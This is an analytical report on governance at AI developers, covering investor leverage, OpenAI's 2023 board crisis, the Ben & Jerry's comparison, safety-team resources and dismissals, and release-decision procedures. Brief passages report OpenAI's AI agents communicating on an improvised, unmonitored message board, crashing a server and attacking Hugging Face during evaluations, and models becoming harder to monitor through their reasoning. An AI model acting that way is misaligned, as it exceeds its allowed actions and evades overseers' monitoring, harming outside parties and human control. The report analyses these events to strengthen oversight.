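- **Consent rights.** A contract can require investors' approval for certain decisions. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe one that Anthropic had before it listed. Some matters could need the approval of either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of a board of seven.
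- **Funding released in stages.** An investor promises a total and pays parts of it as the company meets conditions. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones, according to Zinner.
- **Convertible notes.** These are loans that turn into shares after an event such as a stock market listing. Until then the holder is a creditor, whom the company must repay before shareholders receive anything. Part of Amazon's stake in Anthropic came from notes that converted when the company listed.
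- **Supply contracts.** A supplier may be able to slow deliveries, refuse to renew or take back equipment if the developer pays late.
- **Staff shares.** Employees who hold shares lose money when a decision lowers the company's value, and they can leave.
- **The next funding round.** A company that needs more cash has to satisfy whoever might provide it. The Japanese investor SoftBank made new money for OpenAI conditional on the removal of the cap on investors' returns, and OpenAI removed it in October 2025.
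- **The share price.** After a listing, a fall in the price cuts the value of staff pay and makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. This puts pressure on directors even if shareholders cannot vote them out.

SoftBank's condition is the clearest example, because SoftBank demanded a change in a developer's structure and the change followed. The other examples show only that someone had a right or an incentive. A company may also give in before anyone threatens it, which leaves no evidence of their influence.

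### Microsoft's position at OpenAI

Microsoft committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and held 49% of it before the 2025 restructuring, without a seat on the board. Much of the investment reportedly came as credits for Microsoft's cloud service. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

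After OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. It gave up the seat in July 2024 amid antitrust concerns. Microsoft still cannot appoint a director, but the October 2025 restructuring left it with about 27% of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, and a revised agreement allowed it to pursue AGI by itself.

Microsoft's shares gave it a say over the removal of OpenAI's directors. On Fried and Reiter's reading of the charter, the holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in a year. Not For Private Gain reads the threshold as two-thirds of all shares. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 36% of the shares outside the Foundation, so on either reading it could have protected a director whom the Foundation also wanted to keep. If Microsoft bought none of the shares that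 OpenAI sold in early 2026, it now holds about 30% of those outside the Foundation. On Fried and Reiter's reading, the other shareholders would then have just enough shares to remove a director without Microsoft.

The commercial contract probably matters more than these votes. An assessor should ask for its current version and check who can suspend computing capacity, on what grounds and with how much notice.

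### Suppliers that own Anthropic shares

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought a combined $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside its November 2026 listing. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All seven received Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. After the sale, Amazon, which did not take part, owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%. These figures don't count extra shares that slightly diluted both stakes.

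The sale weakened some of the suppliers' influence. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions. At the listing, Google paid about $10 billion of that, and AMD paid $2.5 billion of its $5 billion. Anthropic now has about $12.5 billion in cash that the two companies could otherwise have withheld until it met their conditions.

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money towards the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock. If Anthropic paused for a year and ordered less equipment, Broadcom could lose sales as well as money on its shares. It would therefore have good reason to object, and Anthropic would have good reason to take the objection seriously. But a threat to cut Anthropic off would be less believable, because Broadcom would damage its own investment and lose a very large customer. Zinner points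 out that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at RAND. The board chose its own members and fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary. Its duty was to OpenAI's mission, and OpenAI had told investors in writing that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

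At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every other director except Brockman and learned that he had lost his job and his board seat. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

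Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The director had a good legal case, because no duty the board owed to investors outranked the mission.

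On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", to run a new AI research team, and assured all of OpenAI's staff that they could have jobs. By Monday 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

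The staff also had money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing their own holdings at zero. A sale of staff shares to Thrive, which closed in February 2024, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation were now worth about $2.8 million.

On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and OpenAI said it would appoint two new ones. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

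The board lost without a court overturning the dismissal, because nearly all the staff were ready to leave together and Microsoft had the money and chips to employ them. Without Microsoft's offer, the employees would have had nowhere obvious to continue the same work. Microsoft, in turn, would have hired little more than two executives if the staff had been unwilling to move.

It is unclear how far employees' shares explain their threat to move to Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders" and makes their interest in profit central to its explanation, while acknowledging that this is partly speculation. Employees who actually moved would have left behind a company whose shares might soon be worthless, but threatening to move was a good way to protect the shares' value if the board gave in. Many employees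 were also loyal to Altman, and the board had given them little explanation for removing him.

As Stokel-Walker recounts, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the directors' decision. Press reports in 2023 had emphasised fears that Altman was commercialising products too quickly, and described his clash with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The board had also reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

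*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors later testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but his case was about OpenAI's mission, not about whether the dismissal was justified. The testimony supports the board's stated reason for the dismissal, though it comes from people defending their own decision. The board's distrust of Altman also affected its ability to oversee safety, because part-time directors learn about models mainly from the chief executive and need to be able to believe him.

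### Guardians who answer to nobody

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, conclude from the episode that mission guardians who choose their own successors are "agents without principals", because nobody can replace them for doing the job badly. Ordinary directors can be replaced by investors if they lose the investors' money. A company also can't easily reward mission guardians for doing the job well, because it can tie a manager's pay to profit but has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity.

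Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and staff all push them towards profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much and harm both investors and the mission, an outcome they call "double trouble". At OpenAI, the directors nearly destroyed the value of the investors' stakes, and then Sam Altman, whom they distrusted, stayed while most of them left. Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the most safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies.

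The evidence for harm to the mission is weaker than the evidence for danger to investors. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and either might eventually have left without a crisis. Judging whether OpenAI became less safe would require knowing how it would have behaved if the board had never acted.

### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter's other example of failure is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to keep a separate board of eleven directors. Nine of them were independent and elected their own successors. They oversaw the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and chose the chief executive.

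Unilever and the board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disputes private for about twenty years. By the board's account, it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021 the directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. They objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Israeli law did not let Zinger refuse customers because of where they lived, so Fried and Reiter conclude that the only way to stop those sales was to leave Israel altogether.

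At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving Zinger the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted the sales to end, but after the settlement Zinger no longer needed a licence that they could refuse to renew.

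In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's board that disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the term limit and the code of conduct requirement.

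Fried and Reiter's account probably overstates how much of Unilever's trouble the guardians caused. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the boycott announcement. They include the chief executive's departure among the consequences, but the headline of the Reuters report they cite for it mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor, not the boycott. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers.

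### How far the comparison holds

Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's guardians by transferring the Israeli business to Zinger, and Microsoft got around OpenAI's in a similar way by offering to hire its staff. A guardian's veto has little effect if the people, technology or rights it covers can be moved out of the guardian's reach. An assessor could therefore ask whether a developer's investors and suppliers have agreed not to hire its staff in large numbers, and whether the board could keep the company running for a month if they tried to.

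In other respects the companies are very different. Ben & Jerry's directors had limited powers and could not direct the company's staff or money, while OpenAI's board ran the whole business. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott lay outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability and philanthropy. By contrast, a board that held back a dangerous model would be carrying out its central mission. The consequences of inaction differ even more. If the guardians do too little, an ice cream maker sells its product somewhere they object to, whereas with an AI developer many people could die. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could pose a major threat, and say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians than without them.

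Their sample is also tiny, with only three companies where guardians could override outside investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no such investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust and foundation need the companies' profits to fund their charitable work. Those exclusions are reasonable, but two failures out of three cannot establish how often such arrangements fail, especially when one of the two that failed had worked tolerably for two decades.

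### Investors' power to remove guardians

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust, a power they call a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly by deterrence, since trustees who fear removal will avoid anything that most investors would think unreasonable. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really at risk, partly because doing so might provoke public criticism and government intervention. They acknowledge that the switch nevertheless makes it harder for the trustees to pursue the mission against investors' wishes.

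Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, when the required majority was still secret. The listing terms set it at 85%, which is so high that the switch may hardly deter anyone. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about a third of the company in shares that normally carry no vote. If only voting shares count, the founders' tenth of the company gives them roughly 15% of the votes, about enough to block the switch by themselves. In that case, Anthropic's trustees are much better insulated from outside investors than Fried and Reiter assumed, and have more reason to worry about the founders.

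### The drift towards profit

Roberto Tallarita, also a law professor at Harvard, fears that guardians will do too little. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he applied "amoral drift", an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, to AI companies. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a listed company and raise its profits by harming the public. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell their shares. Directors who want to stay in charge anticipate such a bid and adopt the harmful strategy themselves.

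A hostile bidder could not easily take over OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company's ordinary shareholders elect a majority of the board. Tallarita identifies other routes to the same result. AI companies need enormous sums of money, and Tallarita wrote in 2024 that investors are unlikely to provide it without getting some control in return. Rivals can also hire away the people who make the company valuable. The law professor Matteo Gatti, summarising the argument in a review for Jotwell, likens Microsoft's plan to employ Altman to "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Finally, a company that ruled out the pursuit of profit would lose capital to competitors that had not ruled it out.

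Tallarita thinks shielding directors from investors would not solve the problem, because somebody still has to make them pursue the mission. He suggests giving outsiders both the power and a reason to enforce it, and trying to make safety profitable. He also wants directors who see AI's risks differently from how its developers see them. But he thinks only governments can manage catastrophic risks in the long run. He allowed that a watertight corporate structure might be possible, but added that "no corporate planner has come up with one", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

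Much of what has happened since fits his prediction. OpenAI removed its profit cap after SoftBank's demand, and xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. As of February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause work on a potentially dangerous model when a competitor had already released one at least as capable. Fried and Reiter attribute that change to competition.

Other events fit Tallarita's account less well. He wrote that state attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, but a year later two of them helped to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control. Their intervention does support his larger point about outsiders with real powers. Anthropic also raised more than $250 billion, including its listing, even though a trust can choose board members. Investors evidently tolerate overseers who must weigh profit against the mission and have never publicly blocked anything,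 but nobody knows whether they would invest if the overseers were stronger.

Tallarita's worry and Fried and Reiter's may describe successive stages of the same process. Guardians who use their power and lose are likely to be replaced by people less willing to use it. Fried and Reiter think this happened at OpenAI, where the new directors presumably got their seats partly because others expected them to behave differently. Fried and Reiter doubt that the current board will endanger investors soon, and think it may well be tempted to put growth first.

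### What defenders of guardians reply

McDonnell and Rozenshtein give a qualified defence based on companies owned by nonprofit foundations, which are common in Denmark. Studies generally find that these companies perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more long-term stability. The evidence on their social effects is scarcer but suggests that they do at least as well. People who answer to no shareholders have evidently run large companies competently for a long time. Fried and Reiter reply that foundations such as Novo Nordisk's want their companies to make money, so the hardest conflict rarely arises. The Danish record is therefore evidence that unaccountable boards need not be reckless or incompetent, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up large profits for safety.

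McDonnell and Rozenshtein still think the structure may have merit if companies and regulators improve it, for example by letting the government appoint one or a few directors. The research on foundations suggests keeping their directors somewhat separate from the business's managers so that commercial aims do not dominate. Anthropic does this better than OpenAI, whose Foundation and company share most of their directors. But foundation-owned companies also tend to do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, which may be harder for Anthropic's trustees because they serve one-year terms.

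## How to judge a safety team's authority and resources

In the earlier virus example, the board has a decision to make only because a safety team tested the model, found the problem and asked for three months. A weaker team might have missed the problem, or managers might have ignored its warning without telling the board. An assessor can judge a team's strength by whom it reports to, how many people and how much compute it has, how early it can study new models, and what happens to members who object. Companies disclose little about any of this, and none of the five frontier developers regularly publishes its safety headcount or the share of its compute that goes to safety.

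### What companies count as safety work

Companies use the word "safety" for several different jobs:

- **Alignment research** aims to make models do what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't.
- **Dangerous-capability testing** measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or break into computer systems.
- **Misuse prevention** includes filters, account bans and monitoring for customers who try to do harm.
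- **Security** protects the models and the company's systems from intruders and, increasingly, from the company's own AI agents.
- **Policy** staff write safety rules and deal with governments.

A developer can fund some kinds of safety work well and others poorly. Misuse prevention tends to grow with sales because every product needs it, whereas a company could stop its alignment research and few customers would notice for months. A single figure for "safety staff" therefore means little unless the company breaks it down by type of work.

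### Whom the teams report to

At OpenAI, the safety teams report to a research executive. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in July 2026 that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who had worked on alignment and on tests for dangerous capabilities. Security and policy have their own heads.

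Jan Leike, who came from OpenAI in May 2024, leads Anthropic's alignment research and reportedly answered to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. In October 2024 Kaplan also took charge of Anthropic's rules on dangerous capabilities. He is one of the seven founders who share the Class F vote, so he is a powerful backer for any warning that convinces him. But he also leads the science that those rules are supposed to restrain. In 2025 the team that tests for dangerous capabilities was in the policy division, outside the research hierarchy.

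In August 2024, one team at Google DeepMind did both alignment research and dangerous-capability testing. The team's executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, and it belonged to a safety organisation led by Anca Dragan. A separate internal council recommends whether projects should proceed.

Less is public about the other two, Meta and SpaceXAI. Meta Superintelligence Labs had a director of alignment in early 2026, but none of the four groups that Meta created in August 2025 was devoted to safety. A former xAI employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was a dead organisation there. One anonymous account is weak evidence, and SpaceXAI may have changed its arrangements since.

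A safety team benefits from reporting to the research chief, who can give it early access to models and a share of the chips, and can change a training run while it is under way. But the research chief is responsible for finishing the model. The arrangement is much safer if the head of safety can take a concern to a board committee without first asking the research chief, so an assessor should find out whether the head of safety has ever done so.

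### The promise of 20% of compute

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the effort over those four years.

OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If its compute tripled every year, as its spending later did, that share would fall to about 7% after one year and 2% after two. A fifth of its 2024 research compute, by contrast, would have cost about $1 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for the total. OpenAI published neither the starting amount nor a schedule, so outsiders could not check whether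 it was keeping its promise.

*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Fortune's report that, according to insiders, the team never received the computing power it was promised. Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever announcing his own departure, and wrote a few days later that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team that month, less than a year after announcing it.

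A useful promise of compute to a safety team states the amount, in chip-hours or as a share of current research compute, and gives a date for each instalment. It also names someone outside the research hierarchy who can confirm delivery. Without those terms, the team has to compete with every other project for chips, and it usually loses when a big training run is behind schedule.

### Closures and departures

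Superalignment was the first of several central teams at OpenAI to close or merge.

| Date | What changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment closed | Its remaining members joined other research teams |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, the adviser on AGI readiness, resigned and his team closed | Other departments absorbed the team |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closed | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, then resigned in July |
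| July 2026 | The safety teams merged into research | Heidecke left and Glaese took over |

Other senior people left around the time of the last merger. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Commercial executives, including the chief revenue officer, also left in the same weeks. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error".

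Departures from a safety team are easier to count than the staff who remain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16, but this was one former employee's estimate of a loosely defined group. The same month, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their AGI safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. They did not give a headcount.

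Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. A safety team can lose much of its authority this way even if its headcount stays the same.

### Access to unreleased models

A safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little except write up the results. To change anything, it needs access to the model during training and records of how the model behaves when used inside the company.

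At least some of OpenAI's safety staff had deeper access to its models than the public has. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, investigated why models of the Astra class had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such research needs much more than the public product.

An assessor should ask which internal runs the safety team's monitoring covers, as well as which models the team is allowed to access, because a team can have access to a model that nobody is monitoring. OpenAI's agents were communicating on an improvised message board from May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. A team noticed the messages in May but did not understand their significance. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its automated chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

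### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

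OpenAI says the three researchers committed a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not say publicly what the violations were.

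The researchers gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about Astra to The Information, and say the article damaged their own work on keeping models monitorable. Their accounts of what led to the dismissals differ:

- **Korbak** says he was told, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "Talking to METR was my job". The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
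- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior people supported the work.
- **Wang** says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

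Outsiders cannot settle whether the decision was justified, because OpenAI may hold evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or its staff's privacy, and someone who does valuable safety work can still break a real rule. However, the researchers say nobody asked them about a rumoured allegation of sharing a board-level memo, so they had no chance to answer it. If that is right, the process was poor, whether or not the decision was justified.

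In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and said he was told that he would not have been fired if he had not sent it. OpenAI cited leaked information and denied that his safety concerns had led to the dismissal. In both cases, the company said it dismissed staff for mishandling information, and those staff had been unusually active in taking concerns beyond their own managers. Two disputed cases do not establish a policy of retaliation, but other employees will know about them when deciding whether to raise a concern.

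Staff had been willing to speak up before October. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". To judge whether the dismissals have discouraged staff from speaking up, it would be better to check whether they still sign such petitions than to rely on either side's description of the culture. Whistleblower laws give some protection, but an employee who raises a concern early usually needs clear company rules about whom they may talk to.

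The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict outside evaluators. In September, Sam Altman had promised to give such evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced that it would embed assessors from four organisations and give them access to some internal models and training processes. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics considered the terms much narrower than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

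OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The programme still gives assessors more access than most outside evaluators have had. But assessors have to tell managers about their conversations with employees, so the programme does little for an employee who is afraid to raise a concern with those managers.

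### Three lines of defence

Banks and other companies that manage serious risks often divide the work into three "lines of defence". The first line is the people whose jobs involve taking risks, such as traders at a bank. The second is the specialists who set limits and check that the first line keeps to them. The third is internal audit, employees who check whether the other two lines are working and report to the board, so that the managers they examine can't suppress the findings.

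In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett applies the model to AI companies and argues that it could expose gaps in responsibility and help boards oversee managers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues specifically for the third line, internal audit, because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go undetected.

At OpenAI, the first line is the researchers and engineers who train, test and run models. The second is mainly the safety teams and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Since July 2026 the safety teams have reported to an executive who also runs research, so the first and second lines share a manager well below the board. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has a third line, meaning internal auditors who examine safety decisions. METR and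 the embedded assessors do some of that work, but OpenAI decides what they may see.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show where each line could have helped. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and three days later, after a patch, the company resumed its cyber evaluations. A strong second line could have insisted on knowing what the agents were doing before the tests restarted. An auditor could have found the monitoring gap months earlier by comparing a list of all internal evaluations with a list of the monitored ones, which requires no insight into how AI agents behave. The July merger did not cause these lapses, because they began before it.

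Such an auditor would be independent only if a board committee appointed them, set their budget and had to approve any dismissal. At OpenAI, this could be the company board's Audit & Risk Committee or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation's committee is probably the better choice, since it has a duty only to the mission and no known staff of its own.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practices. Few auditors understand frontier models, and few AI researchers want to be auditors. But outside evaluators mostly examine particular models and dangers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that such reviews largely miss the risks of using models inside the company before release, and the Hugging Face attack came from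 that kind of use.

### Whether closing a team ends its work

OpenAI's defenders can say that it has been spreading safety work through the company. A safety researcher who works alongside the training team can fix a problem the same day, while a central team may learn about a model late and write reports that nobody building it reads. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* quotes Mark Chen pointing to the demands on safety when explaining the July merger. If every important model needs safety work throughout its development, putting research and safety under one executive is reasonable.

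The history partly supports this argument. Alignment research at OpenAI continued after Superalignment closed in 2024, and two years later Korbak and Balesni were working there on alignment problems central to controlling advanced models. But the closure ended the team's claim to 20% of compute, and Leike took his expertise to a competitor, so the work that continued had no leader who could demand resources for it.

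Records from before and after a merger would show whether a company is spreading the safety team's work across other teams or ending it. If the work is being spread, most of the team's projects still have named owners and chip budgets a year later, and its former members spend about as much time on safety as they did before. Their new managers are judged partly on safety results, and the researchers can still take an objection to the board. If the work is ending, projects lapse without anyone deciding to cancel them, members move to product work or leave, and tests start later or cover less. OpenAI has published none of these records for its 2024 closures, and it is too soon to judge the 2026 merger. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for the merger records now, starting with what each member of Heidecke's teams was working on in June 2026 and who is doing that work today.

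## Who decides whether a model is released

If a safety team finds a danger and asks for more time, OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to delay the release. Executives also make this decision at Anthropic and, as far as outsiders can tell, at Google DeepMind. Each company describes its procedure in a frontier safety framework, published rules that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model needs. These rules are clearest about public release, but one of the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing.

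### One model's path through OpenAI

Suppose the model in the earlier virus example belongs to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would go through five steps:

1. **Testing.** Staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. **Judging the danger.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first. A model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon is "High". One that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one is "Critical".
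3. **Judging the safeguards.** Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protection.
4. **Deciding.** The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. **Reviewing.** The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safety team would therefore get its three months if the chief executive agreed that the existing safeguards fell short. If he thought they were good enough, he could release the model against the group's advice.

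The Safety Advisory Group has little power to resist OpenAI's chief executive. He or his designee appoints its members and chair, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group's main protection is that OpenAI promises to document its recommendations and employees can ask for a summary.

The framework predates the October 2025 restructuring, which gave the Safety and Security Committee its own power to halt a release. The framework does not require the committee's approval before a launch. However, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has referred in testimony to a "final review", which suggests that the committee normally sees a model before release.

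### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer runs the safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the rules Anthropic adopted in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took the post, staff assessed a model's capabilities and safeguards, and then Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided together whether to release it. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need either body's consent.

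Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The company's log of changes includes a requirement to brief the trust regularly. A briefing could alert the trustees to a dangerous release, but it would not let them block it. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say.

Requiring two executives to agree is safer than relying on one if the two might disagree. Kaplan is a fellow founder, which makes him harder to dismiss than an ordinary safety officer but also closer to the person he is supposed to check.

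According to Google (2026), a group called the Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases, while other reviews cover the many products built with those models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Concerns can therefore reach some directors, although Google says the council complements the launch reviews rather than approving releases.

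An assessor would need to know who chairs the Launch Review forum, whether one member can block a release, and who settles disagreements. Alphabet's chief executive and board could presumably overrule the forum's decision to approve or block a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework that the laboratory published in April 2026, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

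### Exceptions and rewritten rules

OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. No independent body decides whether OpenAI has met these conditions. In the virus example, a careless release by a rival could give the chief executive grounds to shorten the three-month delay.

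Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment for cases where a competitor has already released a model at least as capable. If a competitor had already released such a model in the virus example, the decision to wait would depend much more on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

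Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. But he pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions stated that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right about the text, so the original promise was weaker than many people believed.

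The current policy relies more on public goals. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These goals let outsiders check whether Anthropic is doing the safety work it planned, but they do not determine when Anthropic must delay a model's release.

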